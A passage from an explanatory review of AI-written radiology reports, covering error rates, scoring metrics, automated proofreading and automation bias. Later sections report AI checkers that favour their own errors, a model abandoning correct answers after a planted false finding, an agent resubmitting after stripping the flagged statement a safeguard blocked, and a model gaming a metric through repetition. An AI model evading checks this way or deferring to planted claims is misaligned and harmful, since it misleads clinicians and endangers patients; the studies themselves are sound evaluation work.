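- 1 if it contained a critical error, meaning one that might affect the patient's care or require a call to the treating doctor
- 2 if it contained only errors that needed correcting but would not affect care
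- 3 if it was acceptable as it stood

The instructions told reviewers to ignore style. The researchers dropped 39 examinations with missing or invalid reviews, which left 561.

| Measure | MAIRA-X | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Reports with at least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Reports with at least one wrong sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Reports acceptable as they stood | 79.3% | 84.6% |
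| Sentences without errors | 97.4% | 97.7% |

The two sources have almost equal figures in the last row, but reviewers can't mark a sentence as wrong when the finding is missing from the report. MAIRA-X's main weakness was omissions. Its omission rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of the original reports, while its rate of wrong sentences, which included hallucinations, was only 1.3 points higher. One report in the study included a pneumothorax but omitted the flattened edge of the heart beside it, a possible sign that trapped air was pressing on the heart. Reviewers counted that omission as critical.

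The radiologists disagreed here as well. For more than 80% of the wrong sentences and omissions, only one of the three reviewers flagged the problem. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-examined every case in which anyone had reported a critical error and decided each one by majority vote. The critical error rate fell to 3.1% for MAIRA-X and 1.2% for the original reports.

After this second review, MAIRA-X's critical error rate was about two and a half times that of the original reports, up from about one and a half times. The senior radiologists dismissed a larger share of the complaints about the originals, so the initial reviews had understated the relative gap. Even so, roughly 97 of every 100 MAIRA-X drafts had no confirmed critical error.

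MAIRA-X was weak at recognising misplaced lines and tubes, which were only 7.7% of the lines and tubes in the Mayo data. A misplaced tube often needs immediate attention, so the researchers advise radiologists to check the position of every tube on the image. The review was also limited to cases from a single Mayo site.

Radiologists' reports contained critical errors in 3.0% of cases at Mayo and 3b errors in 13.9% of gradings in Seoul. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the Seoul patients were all acutely ill and the graders there used a different scale.

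### Would a radiologist sign it unchanged?

Several studies asked a simpler question, which was whether a radiologist would accept the report as written. The largest is by Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, who tested an early version of AIRead trained on 8.8 million X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. Four radiologists each rated reports for 2,145 X-rays, which gave 8,580 ratings for each source. They would have endorsed 70.5% of the model's reports as their own without changes, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports and 29.6% of those from GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model of the time. (The abstract gives one denominator as 8,680, but its percentage is correct only for 8,580.)

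The same radiologists ranked the specialised model's report best of the three in 60.0% of ratings. The best of three reports can still need correction, so these rankings are a poor substitute for counting errors.

Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) give error counts for Hong's study in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. The model's reports had missed findings in 18.5% of ratings and false findings in 11.3%, compared with 17.8% and 9.7% for radiologists' reports. The review's summary table lists 971 false-finding ratings for the model, which matches the 11.3%. Its text gives 1,527, which would be 17.8% of the total and is evidently an error.

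In a later study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, Hwang and colleagues had seven thoracic radiologists judge reports by KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model. The seven found 88.4% of the model's reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable with minor changes or none, but the model's reports were less often acceptable without any changes. Like AIRead, KARA-CXR had higher sensitivity than radiologists for X-rays with important abnormalities (81.2% against 59.4%) but lower specificity (81.0% against 93.6%).

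An academic model, *CXR-LLaVA*, wrote reports that needed no changes nearly as often as radiologists did. But radiologists rejected 22.0% of its reports outright, compared with 12.0% of the human ones. Two sources can therefore have similar rates of perfect reports but very different rates of bad ones.

The next table sets these studies beside the Seoul and Mayo results.

| Model | AI reports acceptable unchanged | Radiologists' reports acceptable unchanged | Difference (points) |
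|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 58.2% | 43.5% | +14.7 |
| Early version of AIRead | 70.5% | 73.3% | −2.8 |
| KARA-CXR | 66.8% | 75.7% | −8.9 |
| CXR-LLaVA | 51.3% | 54.0% | −2.7 |
| MAIRA-X | 79.3% | 84.6% | −5.3 |

The radiologists' scores range from 43.5% to 84.6%, a wider spread than the AI scores. A figure like "79% of drafts needed no changes" therefore depends as much on the graders and the cases as on the model, and only the difference between AI and radiologist scores within a study is informative. Radiologists scored higher in four of the five comparisons, usually by a small margin. Three of the five models, including the only one to beat the radiologists, come from one company's product line.

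Flamingo-CXR, an older model, is still often discussed. Huang and colleagues report that at least half the raters judged its reports equal to or better than clinicians' reports in 77.7% of 300 cases from one collection and 56.1% of 303 from another. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* cites a critical error rate of 18% for it but gives no corresponding rate for the original reports. These figures are a useful record of where the field started, but they don't describe current systems.

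### CT and MRI

A CT or MRI examination contains far more images than a chest X-ray, and usually more to report. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists graded 100 liver MRI reports, 40 written by a model and 60 by radiologists, with only the images for reference. One accepted 75% of the model's reports and 95% of the radiologists'. The other accepted 70% and 100%. The gap of 20–30 percentage points is much larger than for the better chest X-ray systems.

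The liver model did worst on patients with several tumours. Its score for describing tumours correctly, which penalises both missed and invented ones, fell from 38.4% for patients with one tumour to 21.7% for patients with two or more. In one case it reported two active tumours where there were only the after-effects of treatment, an error that could lead to unnecessary repeat treatment.

CT models can fail in a way that is easy to overlook, by describing scans as normal whatever they show. In *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026), two clinicians graded 100 reports from three versions of a model without knowing which version had written each one. The basic version got the best marks for language, but the clinicians noticed that it often failed in this way. Like the imaginary reader who signs every film as normal, such a model would have a low error rate among mostly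 healthy patients and still be useless.

Researchers studying the newest CT systems have mostly measured how clinicians work with the drafts. *Astra* (2026), for example, describes faster drafting of chest CT reports and more complete abdominal CT reports. Radiologists who tried the model in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) liked its output but agreed less strongly that it had found something they had missed, because they believed they had missed nothing. There is reason to doubt that belief, since the specialists at Massachusetts General Hospital had major disagreements with 32% of their own earlier CT reports. The NV-Reason-CT researchers call their results preliminary perceptions and say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

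### General-purpose models

Patients and doctors also show scans to ordinary chatbots, which have improved quickly at diagnosis. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tests diagnosis on 50 difficult cases. In September 2025, board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Google's new model got 51%.

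A harder version in 2026 tested 16 models on 200 cases. Its score also reflected how confident the reader was in each answer, and models could answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. The leading models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, but the best general-purpose models are clearly much closer to specialists than they were in September 2025.

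General-purpose models have done worse when researchers checked everything they wrote than when researchers checked only the diagnosis. In *HalluCXR* (2026), software flagged hallucinations in 71.1% of GPT-5.1's descriptions of chest X-rays and 71.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Across all the models tested, the rate ranged from 61.9% to 82.3%. A language model used as a judge flagged clinically serious hallucinations in 36.4–80.2% of outputs. These figures depend on automated scoring, which also makes errors, and GPT-5.1 is several versions older than the OpenAI model in the 2026 diagnosis test.

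### Why the rates differ so much

Published hallucination rates range from 0.3% for AIRead to 82.3% in HalluCXR. Much of this gap comes from differing definitions, as AIRead's reports show. Under the narrow definition, graders found a hallucination in 0.3% of their gradings. The broad definition counts every false finding, and AIRead reported an enlarged heart in 89 patients whose CT did not show one, so at least 19% of its 478 reports would contain a hallucination. The radiologists' rate would rise from 0.1% to at least 7%, because they reported a lung opacity in 33 patients who had none. Counting missed findings too, as Alshahrani and Behzad do, would raise both rates further.

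| Source | What counts | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Content that no frontal X-ray could support | 0.3–17.4% | 0.1% |
| Lim and colleagues | Lung opacity reported but absent on CT, share of all patients | 5–24% | 7% |
| Lim and colleagues | Lung opacity on CT but not reported, share of patients with it | 22–84% | 39% |
| Huang and colleagues, on Hong's study | Ratings with a false finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |
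| Huang and colleagues, on Hong's study | Ratings with a missed finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* | Reports with at least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| *HalluCXR* | Outputs that software flags for hallucination | 61.9–82.3% | — |

A model can have a low rate of one error and a high rate of another. Lingshu had the lowest rate of falsely reported lung opacities (5%) because it seldom reported opacities at all, and it missed 84% of the real ones. Anyone quoting a hallucination rate should therefore give the omission rate as well.

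A hallucination rate depends on the model's task as much as on the definition of hallucination. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a model rearranged reports that radiologists had already written. Trainee radiologists found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). In the lowest-scoring reports, the model had usually left out something from the original. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% hallucination rate for such a product, but that rate would not measure how often a model hallucinates when drafting reports from images.

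Models also tend to do worse on images from unfamiliar hospitals. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model on MIMIC-CXR and measured how well the findings in its reports matched those in the original reports. Out of a perfect 1, it scored 0.483 on other MIMIC-CXR cases and 0.071 on 22 examinations from a local hospital. For those 22 examinations, physicians found unsupported comparisons with earlier examinations in 20 of a baseline model's reports and nine of the new model's. The sample is far too small to give a precise rate, but the drop in score is large enough to justify a hospital testing a system on its own patients.

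A hallucination rate also doesn't measure harm. Corbière and colleagues used deliberately altered CT reports, and radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations in them to be clinically insignificant, because an extra finding is often harmless. The share may differ in real drafts.

The quality of the research adds further uncertainty. Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of AI report writing and rated none at low risk of bias, 15 at moderate risk, 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk. Every study therefore had weaknesses that could have distorted its results. Only 36 reported any clinically relevant measure, such as human ratings, errors or reporting time, and only five were prospective or took place in real working conditions. No two studies measured the same outcome in a similar enough way for their results to be combined.

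Huang and colleagues had high or serious concerns about how all 68 technical validation studies in the review handled failed or missing reports. If researchers leave out cases in which a model produced nothing usable, its error rate will look lower than it would be in a hospital. The review covers work published up to mid-May 2026 and excludes preprints, so it doesn't include the Seoul comparison, which appeared that June. The Seoul study had blinded graders and a CT for every patient, but it was retrospective and limited to a single hospital.

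## Can software find the errors in a report?

Ranking five models took the Seoul radiologists 8,604 gradings, far more than a hospital could arrange each time a developer updates a model. Software could do some of this work, but which errors it can find depends on what it can compare a draft with. Researchers who test a model usually have a radiologist's report on the same examination, and a program can score the draft by how it differs from that report. A hospital that uses the model has no such report, because the draft is meant to save someone from writing one. There, a program must look for errors in the text alone or compare the text with the image.

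Programs have become fairly good at scoring drafts against a radiologist's report. Checking a new draft without such a report is much harder, and most of the encouraging results come from tests on wording errors rather than on missed or invented findings.

### Why counting shared words fails

The oldest scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences that a draft shares with the reference report. Suppose a radiologist wrote, "There is a small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." Two invented drafts show the problem:

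- "There is a small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion."
- "Slight fluid around the right lung and no trapped air."

The first draft uses exactly the same nine words as the radiologist but gets both findings backwards. The second is correct but shares only the words "right" and "no" with the radiologist's version. The first draft gets a perfect score when the score is based on single words, and it still scores far higher than the second when the score is based on longer sequences.

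Later scores compare findings instead of words. For RadGraph F1, software extracts the clinical terms from each report and the relations between them (for example, that an effusion is on the right), then measures how much the two sets overlap. RadCliQ combines several scores, weighted to best match radiologists' error counts. Both came from a 2023 study in which six radiologists read AI reports. According to Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, the automated scores tested misinterpreted or overlooked clinical errors that the radiologists noticed.

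More recent scores use a language model as the judge. GREEN calculates its score from the model's count of clinically significant errors of six kinds: false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons that the reference does not make, and changes since an earlier examination that the draft leaves out. RadFact splits both reports into phrases with one finding each and checks whether the other report supports each phrase. An unsupported phrase is a possible false finding if it comes from the draft and a possible omission if it comes from the reference. RadFact does not grade severity.

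### The same sentences in RadMatch

RadMatch, the software from Corbière and colleagues, makes this comparison in three stages and records each one. Here is how its rules apply to the radiologist's sentences and the first draft above.

1. A language model extracts the findings from each report separately. The radiologist's report has an abnormal finding (small right effusion) and a normal one (no pneumothorax). The draft also has one of each (small right pneumothorax, no effusion). Every finding gets a level of importance: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
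2. The model pairs findings that concern the same thing, even if they contradict each other. "Small right pleural effusion" goes with "no pleural effusion", and "no pneumothorax" goes with "small right pneumothorax".
3. Fixed rules and the language model grade each pair. Both pairs disagree on whether the abnormality is present, so both are incorrect. Each error takes the higher importance level of its two findings, which means that the invented pneumothorax counts as serious even if "no pneumothorax" was a routine remark.

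The first draft has two significant errors, one missed finding and one false one. The second draft should have none, because "slight fluid around the right lung" pairs with the effusion and means the same thing. The importance of a normal finding depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. If the doctor ordered a CT to look for a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error.

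Three radiologists audited RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted, but agreed with only 75 of the 100 errors it called significant. Asking the same language model how many significant errors a draft contained worked about as well on most tests, so the three stages didn't make the scores more accurate overall. RadMatch's advantage is that a radiologist can look up each error behind the total and dispute it.

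### How closely the scores match radiologists' judgement

To test scores on CT reports, Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 100 reports three times and insert up to seven errors per version, for a total of 1,072 errors. Two radiologists then compared each version with the original report, without knowing what the model had changed. Together they logged 1,582 errors, counting an error twice if both logged it. The total would have been 2,144 if each had logged exactly the inserted errors.

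Of the 1,582 errors, 9% were omissions and 57% were hallucinations (in the broad sense). The radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant, even though every inserted error was meant to matter. The two radiologists agreed much better on how many errors a report contained (Kendall's tau of 0.69) than on how many were significant (0.40). Kendall's tau is 1 when two graders rank the reports in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

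The next table uses the same measure to compare each score with radiologists' error counts.

| Score | Chest X-ray reports, all errors | Body CT reports, significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | 0.40 |

Most of the older scores are nearly useless on CT, where reports are longer and contain more measurements. RadMatch does as well as a second radiologist on CT, but that is a low standard because the radiologists agreed so little on what was significant.

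Developers also tend to find their own score best. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared four existing scores with a new one, VERT, which generally performed best. GREEN beat RadFact in these tests, the reverse of the CT result above. The scores also tended to miscount omissions, which were the main weakness of MAIRA-X's drafts.

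A score becomes less reliable once developers train a model to maximise it. Corbière and colleagues cite a project that used GREEN this way and got reports up to two and a half times as long, mostly through repetition.

Using a good score on many reports at once can expose faults that an average rating hides. Corbière and colleagues compared CT models with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests, the model's reports had more significant errors than the template. One model, Merlin, mentioned a previous hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal CT reports, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate.

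### Proofreading without a reference report

When there is no second report, a language model can proofread the first. Researchers usually test this by inserting errors into correct reports. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) describes a study at University Hospital of Cologne that inserted 150 errors into 100 reports and mixed those reports with 100 correct ones. GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors. Two senior radiologists found 89.3% on average, and two attending radiologists and two residents (trainees) found 80.0%. The best senior radiologist found 94.7%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report and the fastest person took 25.1 seconds, according to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

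*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with 12 radiologists on 100 Chinese emergency reports containing 64 inserted errors. Six of the radiologists took part in the main comparison, in which the model first received six example reports.

| Reader | Share of the 64 errors found |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with examples | 84.4% |
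| Two senior radiologists | 93.8% and 84.4% |
| Two attending radiologists | 70.3% and 68.8% |
| Two residents | 53.1% and 51.6% |

Without the examples, DeepSeek-R1 found only 60.9%, so the software's performance can depend heavily on how a hospital sets it up. The kind of error also matters. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* reports a detection accuracy of only 66.5% for GPT-4.1, even though it was newer than the Cologne model.

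A careful reader could find most of the errors in the Cologne and Chinese tests without the image, such as "left" in one section and "right" in another, a missing "no", or millimetres instead of centimetres. Shen and colleagues also tested "omissions", and DeepSeek-R1 found all 12, but these were typically abnormalities that appeared in the findings and not in the impression. If neither section mentions a tumour, the text contains no sign of it.

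A text-only check could catch few of the errors in the invented draft for the breathless woman. "There is a small left pneumothorax" is a fluent sentence that contradicts nothing else in the draft, and nothing in the text suggests that she has pneumonia. Proofreading software could flag "unchanged from the prior radiograph" if it had a record that the model received no earlier image, but it would have no basis for flagging the pneumothorax or the nodule.

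Text-only proofreading therefore suits reports that people dictate, where typing and speech-recognition errors are common. It is less useful for AI drafts, whose most harmful errors concern what the image shows.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Tests with inserted errors also make a proofreader's warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice, because half the reports in such tests typically contain an error. Suppose that 3% of a hospital's reports contain an error, and that a proofreader flags 85% of the reports with errors (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of those without (its specificity). Among 1,000 reports:

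- 30 contain an error, and the proofreader flags about 26 of them;
- 970 contain no error, and it flags 97 of them.

Only 26 of the 123 flags are right, or about one in five. This share is the positive predictive value. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

where *p* is the share of reports that contain an error. The table keeps the same sensitivity and specificity and changes only *p*.

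| Reports with an error | Correct flags per 1,000 reports | False flags per 1,000 reports | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 3% | 26 | 97 | 21% |
| 15% | 128 | 85 | 60% |
| 50% | 425 | 50 | 89% |

Real results follow this pattern. When half of the reports had inserted errors, 91.5% of DeepSeek-R1's flags were correct. Shen and colleagues then ran the model on 800 real emergency reports that no senior doctor had yet reviewed. It flagged 207, and senior radiologists confirmed an error in 117 of them, a positive predictive value of 56.5%. At least 117 of the 800 reports, or about 15%, therefore contained an error.

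Errors are much rarer in finished reports than in test reports with inserted errors. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, ran GPT-4 on 10,000 head CT reports that physicians had considered error-free. It found 96 real errors, but only 5% of its flags were correct. The same model had found 84–89% of inserted errors.

In the 3% example, if a proofreader caught every error but its specificity stayed at 90%, only 24% of its flags would be correct. With the original 85% sensitivity, raising the specificity from 90% to 98% would increase the share of correct flags from 21% to 57%. One way to do this is to have a model re-examine each flag before anyone sees it. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026), tried this on 1,000 reports, along with a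 step that first removed irrelevant text. The share of correct flags rose from 6.3% to 15.9%, the number of flagged reports fell by more than half, and the number of real errors found went from 12 to 14.

Another way is to flag a report only when two models agree. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a New York study that did this with 55,339 real chest X-ray reports. Both models flagged 606 of them. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one confirmed it in 163. Since they reviewed only flagged reports, the study can't show how many errors the models missed.

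AI drafts contain more errors than finished reports, so a larger share of the checker's flags should be right. About a fifth of MAIRA-X's drafts needed some correction, and at that rate roughly two-thirds of the flags in the example would be right. But this assumes that the checker still catches 85% of the errors, which a text-only checker won't do if most of them are missed or false findings.

### Giving the checker the image

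A checker with access to the image could in principle find those errors. *CorBenchX* (2025) gave general-purpose models both the chest X-ray and a report with inserted errors. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, detected errors with 50.6% accuracy. Current models read images much better, so this figure mainly shows how hard the task was in 2025.

RAD-LINTER checks chest X-ray reports in two steps. An image classifier first gives the X-ray a score for each of nine abnormalities, such as an effusion. A small language model then compares the report with the scores and flags disagreements, such as "no effusion" alongside a high effusion score. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, tested it on groups of four pairings that combined each of two reports with each of two sets of scores. Only two pairings in each group were consistent, so a checker that ignored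 either the report or the scores could get only half right. RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the pairings correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that used keyword rules.

That design fixed a problem in an earlier version of the test, in which the researchers had inserted errors into the text. A model that saw only the report scored well on that version, which suggests that the inserted errors left clues in the wording. Other tests with inserted errors may have the same weakness.

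The 98.5%, though, measures how well the language model detected disagreements with the classifier. The classifier may be wrong, so the figure is not a rate of finding real errors. RAD-LINTER also checks for only nine abnormalities, so it would not detect that a report had left out a rib fracture if the classifier had no score for one.

*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) describes software that finds errors in the draft and corrects them automatically. It looks for support in the image for each finding and deletes those it can't support. This could remove the invented pneumothorax from the breathless woman's report, but it can't add her missing pneumonia. It could also remove a correct finding that the image software failed to detect.

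### When one model checks another

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, as with two human readers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six fairly small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged whether proposed answers were correct. When checking their own answers, the models accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones.

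All six models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, those ratios imply that it would accept 78–93% of its own. After five rounds of self-correction, the models had corrected only 1.5–5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start.

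An obvious remedy is to use a checker from another developer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) supports this. In that study, eight models ranked their own and each other's answers to doctors' questions, with the authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports similar favouritism in models that handle images, and signs of it between models of the same family.

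Models from different developers still share many mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models will not necessarily be better at checking each other. For chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* reports that five of six models invented abnormalities on normal images, and that models tended to over-report common findings and miss rare ones. A checker with the same tendencies would approve a false report of a common finding and fail to notice when a report left out a rare one.

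A checker may also accept a false finding that it reads. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool.

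The study was a pilot with 20 cases, and the two versions differed in format as well as in the supposed source. The model's resistance to the tool was not clearly good judgement, because it usually gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong. Its explanations did not help in spotting the change. In one case, it described a diaphragm as normally curved, but after the false claim it described the same diaphragm as flattened and cited the image as evidence.

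These results suggest that the checker should read the image before it sees the draft, as blinded radiologists do. But hiding the first answer may not be enough. When Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the models repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79.0% of the time.

Narrower questions worked better. The researchers used the difference between two conflicting answers to define one specific thing to look for, and a fresh copy of the model examined the image for only that. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also led them to reject 12.1% of the correct ones. In a report where most statements are correct, this kind of check could do more harm than good.

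The closest test of AI checking in a radiology workflow, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), used only text. Six AI agents completed simulated paperwork, such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. Without safeguards, 19.4% of attempts led to a serious error. Fixed rules lowered this to 16.7%, and adding an AI checker lowered it to 13.2%. Only 32% of the blocked actions were wrong, and a more powerful checker did no better with the two agents it was tested on. When the safeguards correctly blocked an action, 24% of attempts still ended in a serious error, sometimes because the agent removed the flagged statement and resubmitted the rest.

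## Do clinicians notice the errors in a draft they are checking?

Software still misses many errors about what the image shows, so a hospital that uses AI drafts depends on the radiologist to find them. For imaging reports, there is little direct evidence on the catch rate, which is the share of a draft's errors that the radiologist corrects before signing. One pilot study planted errors in CT drafts, but it had only three readers. Larger studies have tested other kinds of AI advice. In most of them, readers accepted a lot of wrong advice, and some missed cancers they had found without AI.

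### Planted errors in CT drafts

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave 20 chest CTs to one board-certified radiologist and two residents. Each reader reported half of the scans by editing a standard template for a normal chest, and the other half by editing a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 made the drafts by adding the findings from the original reports to the template. For half the cases, it also introduced one to three errors, such as false findings and omissions. The reporting screen highlighted every stated abnormality, correct or not. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

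| | Normal template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median reporting time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Total errors implied by those averages | 11 | 8 |

The drafts cut the median reporting time by 24%, though one reader's average time rose. The difference between 8 and 11 errors could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, it is compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a 75% rise in the error rate. The pilot makes a very large increase in errors unlikely, but it can't show that working from a flawed draft is safe.

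The pilot doesn't give a catch rate either. About 15 of the 30 drafts probably contained planted errors, which would mean 15 to 45 errors in total. If all of them were clinically significant and all eight remaining errors were planted, the readers caught between 47% and 82%. But some of the planted errors were probably insignificant, and any of those that the readers missed would not be among the eight. Four of the pilot's authors worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

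A study from Aachen included more readings and used a model's own errors, but its drafts were forms rather than prose. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six residents and two medical students reported 35 chest X-rays from intensive care. An AI model had already filled in the form with the severity of findings such as an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion, and readers could change any entry.

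The model's entries agreed better with a panel of six experts (kappa 0.81) than the forms did after the readers had edited them (0.71), so on balance the edits made the forms less accurate. However, the model had the advantage of training on the same hospital's X-rays and reports, and none of the readers was a fully qualified radiologist.

The most direct measure of how many errors clinicians catch comes from outside imaging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed text with planted errors and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

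### Wrong advice on mammograms

The other evidence is indirect, because readers saw a category, a mark on the image or a suggested diagnosis instead of a written draft. These studies mostly concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against evidence that the person could have checked. (Some writers use "automation complacency" for trusting a system that has overlooked something, as Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* explains.)

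In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast images. The first 10 mammograms came with correct suggestions from a supposed AI system, and 12 of the next 40 came with wrong ones. According to Roy and colleagues, inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

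These gaps probably overstate the harm. Dratsch compared cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, not the same cases with and without AI, so the right suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair. A reader can also choose the wrong category without making the wrong decision about the patient.

A Milan study led by Filippo Pesapane used subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that altered recommendations shown before the radiologist had decided led to biased decisions in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), so the radiologists resisted nearly two-thirds of them.

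*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real errors made by Lunit, a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it. Anything they remembered from the first round should have helped them in the second.

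### Are omissions harder to catch than false findings?

There is good reason to expect this, because a false finding points the radiologist to a specific place to check. In the draft for the breathless woman, "small left pneumothorax" directs attention to the edge of the left lung, where the radiologist can see that there isn't one. Nothing in the draft points to the pneumonia at the right base, so to find it the radiologist has to search the X-ray as thoroughly as if there were no draft. An explicit denial, such as "the lungs are clear", is easier to catch than an omission because it at least gives the radiologist a statement to check.

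Taib's study supports part of this argument. The AI had also put false marks on the mammograms of 14 healthy women. Without AI, the median reader correctly cleared only about three of the 14 (a specificity of 21%). With AI, median specificity rose to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of ten readers wrongly marked for recall without AI. Only two did so with AI, although it displayed three false prompts.

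The readers caught 39% of the AI's errors of both kinds. The AI made them much worse at finding cancers it had missed, but better at clearing women it had wrongly flagged.

Two other experiments allow a similar comparison. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, asked three radiologists to look for lung nodules on 180 chest X-rays, with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI system. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed scans of the brain's arteries, some of which had false AI findings.

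| Study and readers | AI's error | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, median of 10 | Missed cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues, median of 10 | False mark | 21% | 39% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, reader 1 | Missed nodule | 58% | 67% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, reader 2 | Missed nodule | 67% | 17% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, reader 3 | Missed nodule | 42% | 58% |
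| Matsumoto and colleagues, reader 1 | False box | 100% | 92% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, reader 2 | False box | 58% | 17% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, reader 3 | False box | 100% | 83% |
| Aneurysm study, inexperienced readers | False aneurysm | 63% | 23% |
| Aneurysm study, very experienced readers | False aneurysm | 63% | 63% |

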